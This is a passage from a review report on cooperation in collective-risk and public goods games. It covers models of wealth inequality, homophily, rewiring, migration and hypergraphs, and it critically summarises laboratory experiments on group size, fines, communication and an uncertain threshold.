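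A more serious worry is that the poor copy the rich because the rich have more money, whatever they do with it. Masuda made the same kind of objection to hubs. If players compared the fraction of their endowment they kept, a rich cooperator would score about 0.90 and a poor defector about 0.88. At the same strength of copying, the defector would copy the rich player only about 52 times in 100 instead of 99, so the rich would have little influence.

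Pacheco and Santos also let σ differ between the classes and found that group achievement depended almost entirely on its value for the rich. Achievement fell when the rich quickly stopped worrying as more groups succeeded. In another variant, players treated the risk as zero whenever the success rate was below a cut-off, as if it were too late to succeed. With open copying, cooperation survived cut-offs of up to 60 per cent, but at h = 1 it collapsed at a cut-off of 25 per cent.

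### A few who never stop contributing

Both papers find that a few poor members who always cooperate can largely undo the damage from homophily. In the 2024 model, making 10 per cent of each class contribute unconditionally raised group achievement by about 4 per cent with open copying and about 40 per cent at h = 1. At h = 1, the number of poor cooperators rose from about 40 to about 135, only 16 of whom were unconditional.

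Much of the 16 players' effect probably comes from the weak influence of payoffs on copying, rather than from making contributing worthwhile for everyone else. A poor player's contribution is so small that it barely affects copying. Even if it achieved nothing, a poor cooperator who compared itself with a poor defector would switch only about 55% of the time, and the defector would switch about 45% of the time. Because the unconditional players can be copied but never switch, cooperators accumulate around them. Without random changes of strategy, 16 such players would keep about 94 of the 160 poor contributing even if contributions were useless. If payoffs affected copying more strongly, the same 16 would have fewer followers.

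### When the rich set a bad example

Homophily does harm in these models because the rich cooperate and homophily makes the poor less likely to copy them. In *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models*, Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu (2026) examine what happens when the rich have little reason to act. Rich players, who make up a quarter of the population, and poor players decide whether to cut emissions. Players gain by conforming to those around them, and their choices affect how fast a forest grows. The model is not a collective-risk game.

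When people saw warming as harmful and the poor had little resentment of the rich, letting people copy either class drew the rich into the effort. The forest then covered about 80 per cent of its area after 200 years under a wide range of temperatures. When people copied only their own class, coverage was mostly about 50 per cent. When warming seemed less harmful and resentment was strong, the rich did almost nothing. Their inaction spread to the poor if people could copy either class, but if people copied only their own class, the poor organised among themselves and kept coverage at about 45 per cent. If the rich were less than about a tenth of the population, restricting copying to each class made no difference in this second case.

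An earlier model that Wisniewski and colleagues build on found that homophily always led to higher peak temperatures. Wisniewski and colleagues' own result seems more plausible as a general rule, because separating the classes makes the poor less likely to copy the rich, and the effect of that depends on whether the rich set a good or a bad example. In the wealth models based on the collective-risk game, the rich set a good example because they stand to lose the same fraction of their wealth as the poor and need fewer contributors to save it. The assumption that both lose the same fraction is doubtful if rich countries are better protected from the damage, as Galrinho thinks they are.

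### Dropping and forming ties

Players may also be able to change whom they play with. An early reason to study this was that fixed networks helped cooperators mainly when players had few ties. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) discusses this limitation. Pacheco's *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* describes a model in which players seek new ties at different rates, judge each tie by how productive it is, and break ties at different rates.

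Suppose that any two unconnected players form a tie at a rate of 1, that two cooperators break theirs at a rate of 1/4, and that ties involving a defector break at a rate of 4. In the long run, two cooperators are tied for 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80 per cent, of the time. Any other pair is tied for 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. In a two-player game where a cooperator pays 1 to give the other player 3, the average payoffs change as follows:

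| | Fixed tie | Changing ties |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 2 | 1.6 |
| Cooperator with defector | −1 | −0.2 |
| Defector with cooperator | 3 | 0.6 |
| Defector with defector | 0 | 0 |

Defecting is always better when ties are fixed, but when ties can change, it is better to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. This makes the game a coordination problem, with a tipping share of one sixth. As Suzuki and Arita note, rapid changes in a network can be understood as transforming the payoffs.

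This works only if ties change much faster than behaviour, so that defectors lose their partners before many people copy them. If copying is much faster than rewiring, strategies spread while the old ties are still in place, and the original payoffs apply.

Moreira, Pacheco and Santos (2013), in *Evolution of collective action in adaptive social structures*, extended the analysis to groups. They showed mathematically that changing ties can turn an ordinary public goods game into one with both coordination and coexistence. Cooperators tend to spread once their share of the population passes a tipping point, then settle at a stable share alongside defectors. The collective-risk game has the same pattern, but here it arises even though groups have no success threshold. In the finite populations they studied, chance helped cooperators become a majority, though some defectors remained.

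The collective-risk game has a tipping share and a lasting share even without rewiring, so rewiring would only change their values. The size of the change can be estimated from the 80 and 20 per cent figures, for groups of six with M = 3, c = 0.1 and r = 0.9. Suppose each player draws five partners from current ties. If 3 per cent of the population cooperates, about 12 per cent of a cooperator's partners do, while a defector's partners still match the population. The tipping share then falls from 13 to about 3 per cent. The lasting share rises only from 72 to about 74 per cent, because nearly every cooperator is already in a successful group and defectors still find enough cooperators to protect them. In this example, changing partners mainly helps cooperation get started.

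However, people may not behave as the theory assumes. In the experiments in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, which had 1,529 participants, people cooperated most when ties changed at an intermediate rate. When ties changed too quickly, defectors formed ties with cooperators faster than the cooperators could break them.

### Moving away from danger

Leaving a bad group does not require knowing who is to blame. In the migration model of Chen and colleagues, players on a square lattice with empty sites respond only to danger. A player and its neighbours, of whom there are at most eight, form a group. A group of n players has a target of T = αn cooperators, and if it has only n_C, its members lose what they have left with probability

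r = [(T − n_C)/T]^s

The risk is proportional to the shortfall when s is 1, but even a small shortfall is very dangerous when s is close to zero. (Chen and colleagues call this exponent β, which this report uses for the strength of copying.) Each player moves to a random empty site next to its own with a probability equal to the average risk it faces. It then compares itself with a neighbour and may copy it.

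Chen and colleagues illustrate the results with four simulations that start with cooperators, defectors and a mixture of the two in separate blocks. Players fill 30 per cent of the sites, and cooperators contribute half their endowment.

| Target α | Exponent s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | Defectors take over |
| 90% | 0.2 | Cooperators take over |
| 80% | 0.6 | Defectors take over |
| 80% | 0.1 | Cooperators take over |

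In all four, the block of defectors breaks up, because its members are in constant danger and keep moving. The outcome then depends on what happens when they reach cooperators. At a target of 20 per cent, a full group of nine needs only two cooperators, so a defector who moves into a cooperative area is safe and earns more than those around it. Its neighbours copy it until too few cooperators are left to meet the target. At 90 per cent, a full group needs all nine to cooperate, so an arriving defector puts itself in danger. It then copies a cooperator and stops moving, and the cooperative area grows.

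The exponent s has a similar effect. In a group of nine with a target of 80 per cent and six cooperators, the risk is 84 per cent at s = 0.1 but 34 per cent at s = 0.6. At the higher value, defectors on the edge of a cooperative area often keep their money while making their neighbours less safe.

Surprisingly, thinly spread cooperators did better than compact clusters. At a target of 80 per cent, defectors invaded the compact block, but thinly spread cooperators later won back the area. Chen and colleagues explain that a defector entering a thin formation immediately lowers its group's income. This is partly because, at that target, a group of five to nine can succeed with one defector, but a group of two to four cannot. A defector inside a dense cluster can therefore free-ride safely, whereas one that joins three scattered cooperators makes the group fail.

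Cooperation was highest at intermediate densities. Thin formations need empty space, so cooperators on a nearly full lattice had to rely on compact clusters and survived only when conditions were favourable. When the lattice was nearly empty, they were too scattered to form areas that could resist defectors.

The benefit of migration depends on players moving in response to risk. When Chen and colleagues replaced risk-driven migration with a fixed probability of moving, cooperation was always lower, and much lower at high fixed rates. Random movement breaks up all kinds of groups, whereas risk-driven players leave failing groups and stay in successful ones, so defectors' groups dissolve and cooperators' groups last.

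These results seem to contradict the lattice study in which a very high target and a sharp risk wiped out cooperation. The payoffs explain some of the difference. In the migration model, cooperators in failing groups do about as well as defectors when the risk is very sharp, so enough cooperators can gather by chance for a group to succeed. The simulations would be worth repeating with Santos and Pacheco's payoffs, which may reduce the advantage of moving.

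### A limit on cooperative ties

A player who is free to choose partners may still be unable to keep up with all of them. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Edge Games*, study this limit in an ordinary public goods game in which the ties are the players. Each tie is either cooperative or not, and it belongs to two groups, each made up of all the ties to the person at one end. If more than θ ties in a group are cooperative, that person is overloaded and the group earns nothing. Their example is delivery drones that can each serve only a few warehouses and hubs at a time.

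Suppose everyone has k = 8 ties and can manage θ = 4 cooperative ones. A tie that becomes cooperative contributes 1 to the group at each end, and each group multiplies this by a factor m and divides it equally among its eight ties. At m = 12, the tie gets back 1.5 from each end, or 3 in total for the 2 it contributed. If one end is already overloaded, the tie gets back only 1.5, so cooperating is a net loss. At m = 18, it would get back 2.25 from the other end alone, so cooperating is worthwhile despite the overload.

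Wu and colleagues therefore find that cooperation stays within the limit when m is between k and 2k, with slightly fewer than half the ties cooperative in this example. Above 2k, cooperation can become what they call excessive, depending on how many ties start out cooperative. Without a limit, every tie becomes cooperative once m exceeds k, and raising the reward for cooperation is harmless. With a limit, raising the reward can overload the people who are supposed to cooperate.

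A group in this game fails when it has too many cooperators, which is the reverse of the threshold in a collective-risk game. Still, the game raises a doubt about the hub models, in which a player with 60 neighbours can contribute to 61 groups without difficulty. If such a hub could manage only a few commitments, most of its groups would have to succeed without it. This game also treats each tie as a single decision, so it leaves out cases where one person wants to work together and the other does not.

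### What a person can do and a country cannot

A person can often drop an unreliable partner, join another group or move to a safer town. A government can also leave a treaty, decline to join one or choose whose policies to copy, though its staff for negotiations is limited, just as a person's time is. It cannot move its territory or choose which countries' emissions affect its climate.

Adaptive ties and migration both protect cooperators by changing who shares their losses. When a player drops a defector, that defector can no longer cause the player's group to fail. But a country that ends its cooperation with a heavy polluter still suffers from the pollution. Even when the danger is local, such as a flooding river, downstream countries cannot replace their upstream neighbour, although some of their residents may be able to leave.

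A country can still withdraw other benefits, such as trade, from those that do not contribute. This is a penalty that may change their incentives, but neither the rewiring models nor the migration model tests it. The wealth models fit countries better in this respect, since players can change only their behaviour, not their groups. But these models still divide 200 countries into groups of six that succeed or fail separately.

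## Exact results for networks of groups

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 derive formulas for when a network of groups favours cooperation. The formulas make it easier to see what the outcome depends on than simulations of particular networks and payoffs. The derivations assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy. Most of the papers study the ordinary public goods game, and only one works out a game with a success threshold.

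### Groups instead of pairs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are all tied to one another. They might sit on one committee of three, or they might have three separate two-person agreements. The ties are the same in both cases, but the games are different. If a group needs two cooperators to succeed, the committee still succeeds when Carla defects, as long as Ana and Ben cooperate. With separate agreements, her defection makes two of the three fail.

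A hypergraph records which of these arrangements applies. The simplest case to analyse is a regular hypergraph, in which every group has m members (N in the one-shot game) and every player belongs to k groups.

### Weak selection and the takeover test

Under weak selection, payoffs barely affect whom a player copies. Lin and colleagues set the strength of selection at 0.01 in their main simulations. At that strength, a player choosing between two peers whose payoffs differ by one unit copies the better-off peer 50.25 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent at the strength Santos and Pacheco used.

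Chance therefore drives most of the process. If nobody changes strategy at random, either cooperation or defection eventually takes over the whole population. The probability that a few newcomers of one type take over is called their fixation probability. Lin and colleagues compare this probability for a few cooperators among defectors with that for the same number of defectors among cooperators. Selection favours cooperation if the cooperators' probability is higher.

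This is a modest standard. In a population of 500, a single cooperator would take over one time in 500 if payoffs had no effect, and under weak selection a favoured cooperator does only slightly better. The test shows only whether payoffs push the population towards or away from cooperation, and does not give the tipping share, the lasting share or group achievement.

### How widely players look for someone to copy

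In Lin and colleagues' model, a player about to change strategy picks s of its k groups at random and looks at q other members of each. It then copies one of these peers, slightly favoring those with higher average payoffs.

Let a_j be the payoff of a cooperator whose group contains j other cooperators, and b_j the payoff of a defector in the same position. In a large population, selection favours cooperation if

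Σ [ηF_j + G_j] · (a_j − b_(m−1−j)) > 0, summed from j = 0 to m − 1

Each term compares a cooperator who has j cooperating partners with a defector who has j defecting partners. The weights F_j and G_j depend on k, m and the initial number of newcomers, and reflect how often these situations arise while one strategy replaces the other. F_j refers to groups that include the copied player but not the copying player, and G_j to the group they share.

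The way players choose whom to copy affects the condition only through η, which is

η = 1 + k(m − 1) / [(1/D − 1)(k − 1)(m − 1) + 1], with D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1)

D, which Lin and colleagues call information diversity, is the probability that two consulted peers picked at random come from different groups. If all the peers come from one group, D is 0 and η is 1. If no two come from the same group, D is 1 and η has its highest value, k(m − 1) + 1.

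η matters because copying within a group tends to spread defection, while copying between groups can spread cooperation, as the one-shot game showed. A higher η gives more weight to the differences between groups.

For the ordinary, linear public goods game with a multiplier of R, the condition becomes

R > m(k − 1)/k + m/(kη)

With three players per group and three groups per player, the condition becomes R > 2 + 1/η. The next table gives the critical multiplier for four ways of consulting peers. Its last column is for the threshold game described below.

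| Groups consulted | Peers per group | D | η | Critical R, linear game | Critical R, threshold game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.14 | 0.50 |

In a linear three-person game, defecting is the better choice only when the multiplier R is below 3. If the critical multiplier is 3, selection therefore never favours cooperation in a true dilemma. Consulting one peer from each of three groups lowers the critical multiplier to about 2.14.

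Consulting everybody is slightly worse than consulting one person per group, because it adds comparisons within groups. Consulting one peer from each of two groups works as well as consulting one from each of three, since D is 1 in both cases. Consulting peers from several groups helps less when players belong to more groups. In groups of four with six groups per player, the critical multiplier falls only from 4 to 3.37.

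Players in this model ignore their own payoff. Lin and colleagues also let a player count itself among the candidates, which lowers D to (sq − q)/(sq + 1). This raises the critical multiplier from 2.14 to 2.45 when a player consults one peer from each of three groups. If a player compares itself with just one peer, as under the imitation rule in most of the earlier simulations, D is 0 and η is 1. For the linear game, a regular network of groups then offers no advantage over random mixing, at least under weak selection.

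The condition is an approximation that assumes a player's groups have few other members in common, so that following ties from group to group rarely leads back to the same people. It agreed well with simulations of 500 players, including some in which selection was ten times stronger. Lin and colleagues also simulated unequal hypergraphs, including one based on the membership of US Senate committees, and found that consulting peers from more groups helped there too. When group sizes were very uneven, consulting two peers from each of two groups, instead of two from a single group, lowered the critical value by about 12 per cent in the linear game and 14 per cent in the threshold game.

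On any regular hypergraph, a rule with higher information diversity provably favours cooperation in every social dilemma where a rule with lower diversity does, and in some others. Network structure does not always help cooperation. In a snowdrift game, where cooperators share a fixed amount of work, cooperation needed a higher reward on regular hypergraphs than under random mixing when information diversity was low, but a lower reward when it was high.

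### A game with a threshold

In Lin and colleagues' threshold game, every player has an endowment of 1 and a cooperator puts all of it into the fund. If at least d members contribute, the fund is multiplied by R and shared equally among all m members, and defectors keep their endowments as well. If fewer contribute, everybody ends up with nothing. The critical multiplier is

R* = m Σ [F_(j−d+1) + G_(j−d+1)/η] / {mF_(m−1) + Σ (j + 1)[F_j − F_(m−2−j)]}

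where both sums run from j = d − 1 to m − 2.

Take groups of three that need two cooperators, with three groups per player and only a few cooperators at the start. The paper's polynomials then give F_0, F_1 and F_2 in the ratio 9 : 12 : 19. On the same scale, G_0 and G_1 are both 10, and G_2 is zero. Therefore

R* = 3(9 + 10/η) / [3 × 19 + 2(12 − 9)] = (27 + 30/η)/63

This is about 0.90 when all peers come from one group and 0.50 when they come from three. It would be 1 in a large, randomly mixed population. The network therefore helps a little even at η = 1, unlike in the linear game.

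Cooperation can succeed even when the multiplier R is below 1, which means that the fund shrinks. At R = 0.5, three cooperators each end up with half of what they paid in, but they would have had nothing if they had all defected.

Lin and colleagues' game differs from the standard collective-risk dilemma in several ways. A group below the threshold loses everything for certain instead of with probability r. Each contribution beyond the threshold raises the other members' payoffs, whereas in the standard dilemma it benefits nobody. A cooperator also contributes the whole endowment instead of a fraction c. The critical multipliers therefore provide little information about the cost-to-risk ratio.

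### Applying the condition to the collective-risk dilemma

Lin and colleagues apply their general condition to three games, none of which is the standard dilemma. But the one-shot payoffs of Santos and Pacheco meet the paper's definition of a social dilemma whenever r is greater than c, so the condition applies to them too. It gives an upper limit on c/r, below which selection favours cooperation. The following limits are for groups of six, with three groups per player and few newcomers at the start:

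| Success threshold M | Random mixing | Peers from one group | One peer from each of three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2 or 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

At a cost of 0.1 and a threshold of three, selection favours cooperation under random mixing when the risk is above 0.60. On the network, the risk must be above 0.55 if players consult one group and 0.38 if they consult three. Consulting three groups instead of one therefore lowers the required risk much more than the network alone does.

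The limit under random mixing is 1/6 for every threshold. This is the average of Γ(x), the probability that a contribution is decisive, over all shares of cooperators. The earlier limit for a lasting share was the peak of Γ(x), about 0.35 for a threshold of three. The takeover test is stricter because cooperators must pass through every share to take over a population, including shares at which contributions are rarely decisive.

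If players consult only one group, the network helps slightly at middle thresholds and hurts at the extremes. The border calculation for the lattice also favoured middle thresholds, but the gain is far smaller here, even though the middle column also covers the imitation rule. One likely reason is that payoffs mattered much more in the lattice simulations, so a successful cluster could grow quickly. Under weak selection, clusters form and break up mostly by chance.

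The choice of test also matters in threshold games. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no effect, rather than whether it does better than a single defector. The paper gives a condition for any game in groups of three but applies it only to games without a threshold.

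With collective-risk payoffs, the two tests can differ widely. Suppose each player belongs to three groups of three and consults all six peers. By Sheng and colleagues' test, c/r must be below 0.56 if one cooperator is enough and below 0.29 if all three are needed. By Lin and colleagues' test, the limit is 0.42 in both cases. Both tests give a limit of 0.49 when two of the three must cooperate. When one cooperator is enough, a lone cooperator can save its groups, which helps it spread, but a lone defector among cooperators also does well because its groups remain safe. When all three must cooperate, a lone cooperator and a lone defector both do badly.

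### When each cooperator adds more, or less

For the linear game, Sheng and colleagues find that a single cooperator has a better-than-neutral chance if the multiplier exceeds mk/(k + 1), which is 2.25 for groups of three with three groups per player. Lin and colleagues' formula gives the same value when players consult all their peers, because the two tests are equivalent in linear games.

Sheng and colleagues also study returns that rise or fall with each additional cooperator, and find that the network lowers the required return in both cases. If every cooperator adds 1.5 times as much as the one before, the first cooperator's contribution has to produce 1.55 times the amount contributed, compared with 2.18 under random mixing. If every cooperator adds half as much as the one before, it has to produce 3.44 times that amount, compared with 4.24. Increasing returns resemble a threshold in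 that a lone cooperator achieves less than one who joins others, but there is no point at which a group suddenly becomes safe.

In an extension of the model, the chance of copying a behaviour rose more than proportionally with the number of group members who adopted it. This kind of conformity raised the critical ratio, because a rare cooperator is usually outnumbered, while a preference for rare behaviour lowered it.

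Behaviour can also change the returns. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, a group switches between a high and a low multiplier. The probability of getting the high multiplier is the share of cooperators in the group raised to a power that measures how sensitive the environment is to defection. At a power of 3, a group of five with one defector gets the high multiplier about half the time. In simulations, cooperation does not change in proportion to this sensitivity. The game remains linear within each round, so the model has feedback between behaviour and returns but no success threshold.

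### Meeting the same people in several groups

The formula mk/(k + 1) assumes that a player meets different people in each group. In *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, Guo, Meng and Li (2025) derive the same formula for the linear game and then examine what happens when groups overlap more. They arrange 100 players in a ring, with four members per group and four groups per player, and vary only who belongs to which group.

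In one arrangement, no two players share more than one group, so each player has 12 partners. The critical multiplier is 3.35. In another, every group consists of four adjacent players on the ring, so each player has six partners and shares three groups with each of the two closest. Guo and colleagues' formula gives a lower critical multiplier for this arrangement, 2.61. Repeated contact with the same few people makes it more likely that a cooperator's partners also cooperate, much as having few neighbours does on an ordinary network.

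For large populations, Guo and colleagues conclude that the formula without overlap gives the highest critical multiplier among the arrangements they compare. A multiplier above that value should therefore also be high enough for groups that share several members, as real groups often do. The result applies to linear games and may not carry over to threshold games, where one defector could cause several overlapping groups to fail together.

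Another case is a set of communities that have no members in common, with each community playing as one group. If people can only copy members of their own community, selection never favours cooperation, because everyone in the community receives the same return but only cooperators contribute. Selection can favour cooperation if the communities are linked, either by an extra group with one member from each community or by a single person who belongs to all of them. The extra group works better when communities have at least as many members as there are communities. The shared person can work better when there are many small communities. When communities are very large, the two methods are almost equally effective.

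### Choosing a group before choosing a person

Besides consulting several groups, players could judge the groups directly. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) derived conditions for cooperation in public goods games on hypergraphs of any shape. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, extend this approach to five rules in which a player chooses one of its groups and then a person in that group. All their results are for the linear game with weak selection.

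For a large population with three players per group, three groups per player and as little overlap as possible, their formulas give the following critical multipliers:

| Choice of group | Choice of person | Critical R |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers successful groups | At random | 1.80 |
| Prefers successful groups | Prefers successful people | 2.25 |
| Prefers successful groups | Prefers successful people, and may keep its own strategy | 2.57 |
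| At random | Prefers successful people | 3 |
| At random | Compares itself with one random person | 3 |

The most effective rule is to choose a successful group and then copy a random member. Groups with many cooperators tend to be successful, but the most successful people within a group are its defectors, and copying at random avoids favoring them. The values of 3 in the last two rows agree with Lin and colleagues' result for consulting a single group.

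Overlap between groups helps here as well. If each group consists of three neighbours on a ring, the critical multiplier for the best rule falls from 1.80 to about 1.42. Wang and colleagues suggest that more contact between societies could therefore encourage international cooperation. This seems to go well beyond the model, which requires people to recognise successful groups but ignore which of their members are doing well. A government that admired a successful climate agreement might well notice that some of its members had contributed nothing.

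A threshold could make this rule more powerful, because groups that succeed do much better than groups that fail. It could also make the rule useless at the start if no group has enough cooperators to succeed. None of the five rules has been worked out for that case.

In *When groups attract* (2026), players can also switch over time between copying rules that focus on individuals, on groups or on both. Greater overlap between groups could again promote cooperation.

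### Unequal memberships

Findings differ on the effect of players who belong to more groups than others. Wang and colleagues find that unequal numbers of memberships tend to raise the critical multiplier, although the inequality makes little difference under the best of the five rules. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, find that these hubs promote cooperation.

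The likely explanation is how payoffs are combined, which also matters for hubs in simulations on ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues average a player's payoffs over its groups, while Llabrés and colleagues add them up, so a hub's payoff grows with its number of games. The two studies also use different games and copying rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how payoffs are combined.

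Llabrés and colleagues simulated 2,400 players, who belonged on average to six pairs and two groups of three. In pairs, the second cooperator added half as much as the first, while in groups of three, each additional cooperator added one and a half times as much as the one before. This game is nonlinear but, like Sheng and colleagues' games, has no threshold. When everyone had the same number of memberships, the results closely followed those for random mixing. Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to the copying rule, in which players compare themselves with one randomly chosen peer. Lin and colleagues' result for η = 1 is consistent with this explanation.

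On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation appeared at lower benefits, and more than one outcome could be stable. The result depended heavily on which players cooperated at the start. Cooperation spread at a clearly lower benefit when the initial 5 per cent of cooperators were hubs, but it needed a higher benefit than under random mixing when they were the players with the fewest memberships.

It also helped if the players in many pairs were also in many groups of three. This extra advantage disappeared when they were different players, but the scale-free hypergraphs still needed a lower benefit than the regular ones. *When groups attract* reports a related effect, in which cooperation can do better when players with many memberships tend to belong to the larger groups.

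Small groups can also sit inside large ones. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, measure this overlap as the fraction of pairs whose two members also play together in a group of three. They simulate 1,500 players, each in four pairs and two groups of three, and swap partners between pairs to reduce the overlap without changing anyone's number of games. A player may cooperate in pairs and defect in groups of three, or the reverse, and sometimes copies a peer's behaviour from one setting to the other. They conclude that the overlap plays a crucial role and can raise cooperation above the level in models where players behave the same way everywhere.

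One version of the three-player game is fairly close to a collective-risk dilemma with a threshold of two. A player does better by cooperating if exactly one of the others cooperates, but by defecting if both do, and cooperating alone brings a loss. Two cooperators and one defector are therefore an equilibrium, as is full defection. Unlike in a collective-risk dilemma, there is no sudden loss below the threshold, because even a single cooperator benefits the other two. Still, the result suggests that countries might find a three-way agreement easier to sustain if some of them already cooperate in pairs, provided they carry the habit from one agreement to the other.

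## Experiments with separate groups: size, communication and an uncertain threshold

Most of the simulated players described so far copy whoever earns more. People can also plan ahead, trust each other, get discouraged or pay more than their share, so real groups may not behave as the analysis of isolated groups predicts. The experiments below test the game without a network, with each participant in only one group.

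### Larger groups fail more often

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the bystander effect via decreasing group size*, compared pairs of students with groups of 20 at Wenzhou University in China. Each student started with 20 points and contributed 0, 1 or 2 points in each of ten rounds. A group needed ten points per member, and if it fell short, its members had a 50 per cent chance of losing their remaining points. Students saw the group's total after each round but could not talk to each other.

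Half of the 40 pairs failed, and so did all four groups of 20. The average contribution was 8.8 points in the pairs and 5.4 in the large groups.

Four groups are too few to estimate reliably how often large groups succeed. If they had the same 50 per cent chance as the pairs, all four would still fail one time in 16. Fisher's exact test, which also allows for chance in the pairs' results, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference in success rates is not statistically significant. The contributions are better evidence, because the large groups raised only about half of what they needed. The number of participants is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues report 80, but 40 pairs and four groups of 20 would require 160 if nobody played in more than one group. If the same students played in both sizes of group, the two sets of results are not independent.

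Two other experiments used the same risk and the same threshold, half of the group's money. Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games*, studied 720 students in groups of two, five and ten, most of which faced fines for not contributing. Without fines, the average contribution was 7.6 points in groups of two, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten. Wang, Jusup and colleagues, in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, studied 351 students in groups of three, seven and eleven, about half of which could exchange simple messages. The table shows the success rates of groups without fines or messages.

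| Group size | Experiment | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pairs and groups of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| 3 | Messages | just over 50% of 11 |
| 5 | Fines | about 10% |
| 7 | Messages | over 30% of 8 |
| 11 | Messages | about 10% of 8 |
| 20 | Pairs and groups of 20 | 0 of 4 |

Within each experiment the larger groups did worse, which agrees with the theory, although groups of five did worse than groups of seven from a different university. The theory matches the level of cooperation less closely. In all three experiments, as in the 2008 game at the same risk, players who reached the target were no better off on average than if nobody had paid. The cost-to-risk ratio is therefore 1, and in theory cooperation would die out in a randomly mixed population at any group size. People cooperated more than that, perhaps because many prefer a certain sum to a gamble.

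Jiang and colleagues also simulated players who copied higher earners. About 10 per cent of simulated groups of five failed, compared with 70 per cent of groups of seven and all groups of 19 or more. The simulations seem to match the experiment only in that larger groups failed more often, although the researchers describe the match as very good. Given that trend, at most about a tenth of simulated pairs should have failed, whereas half of the real pairs did.

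Larger groups can fail more often even if their members contribute just as much. In the experiment with messages, group size had no significant effect on the average contribution per person. Suppose that a group needs an average of 20 units per player to reach its target, but players contribute 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. If they choose independently, a group of three will reach its target about 28 per cent of the time, a group of seven 19 per cent and a group of eleven 13 per cent. The average in a large group is usually close to 18, while a small group is more likely to include enough generous players to reach 20. If players contributed slightly more than necessary on average, larger groups would do better. This can be only part of the explanation, because real players respond to one another, and it cannot account for the lower contributions at Wenzhou.

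### Fines

In the experiment with fines, a player who paid nothing in a round could be fined 3 points. The experimenters set the probability of a fine in advance, and the whole group shared a cost of 1 point for each fine.

Fines made little difference until they were very likely. When they were certain, average contributions rose to between 10.0 and 10.3 points at all three group sizes, and every group of ten reached its target. In groups of ten, 87 per cent of players contributed exactly the fair amount, and fewer contributed the maximum.

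It is not surprising that fines worked when they were certain, since a player would save 1 point by not contributing and lose at least 3. Contributing is then the better choice whatever the others do, so there is no longer a dilemma. The behaviour at lower probabilities is harder to explain. In a group of five with a 60 per cent chance of a fine, a player who contributes nothing saves 1 point and loses about 1.9 on average, but players still contributed nothing in roughly 30 per cent of cases.

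Jiang and colleagues think players underestimated the danger. Each time a player contributed nothing, the experimenters asked whether the player expected a fine, and players said yes less often than fines occurred. But players who expected a fine had a good reason to contribute, and the experimenters did not ask contributors. The answers would therefore look too optimistic even if the players as a whole judged the danger correctly.

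The paper also concludes that larger groups need larger fines. But the fine was always 3 points, so the evidence is about how likely the fine has to be. Only 16 groups of ten were tested, across at least four probabilities, or about four groups for each.

### Yes-or-no messages

Wang, Jusup and colleagues let players in some groups communicate only by answering up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to pay more. Everyone then saw how the majority had answered.

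The success rate rose from just over 50 to over 90 per cent in groups of three, and from over 30 to over 60 per cent in groups of seven. In groups of eleven it rose from about 10 to about 20 per cent, which probably means one more successful group out of eight. Two replications, one with 126 people in northern China and one with 112 people from 33 countries, gave nearly the same success rates.

The messages seem to have stopped people from giving up. Many groups fell behind in the early rounds. Among the groups that eventually failed, those without messages fell further and further behind, while those with messages kept trying and typically missed the target by a small amount. But players who narrowly miss the target end up worse off than if nobody had contributed. Communication was clearly worthwhile in the small groups, where nearly all succeeded, but it may have left players in groups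 of eleven poorer on average.

Wang, Jusup and colleagues attribute the improvement to the encouragement players got from each other's answers. This is plausible, but the groups without messages did not answer the questions either, so thinking about the target after every round might have had some of the same effect. The players who usually paid nothing hardly changed their behaviour, so most of the improvement came from people who were already willing to contribute.

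### Not knowing where the threshold is

Every group so far knew exactly how much it had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when groups do not know this, using 40 groups of ten students in Magdeburg, Germany. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive chips at €1. Every chip bought gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member suffered a loss. The students chose only once, after each had proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

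| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average pledge per player | Average bought by group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold did a great deal. Students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but then bought only about half of what they had pledged. Only four of their 20 groups bought more than 100 chips. Those four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and it struck all of them.

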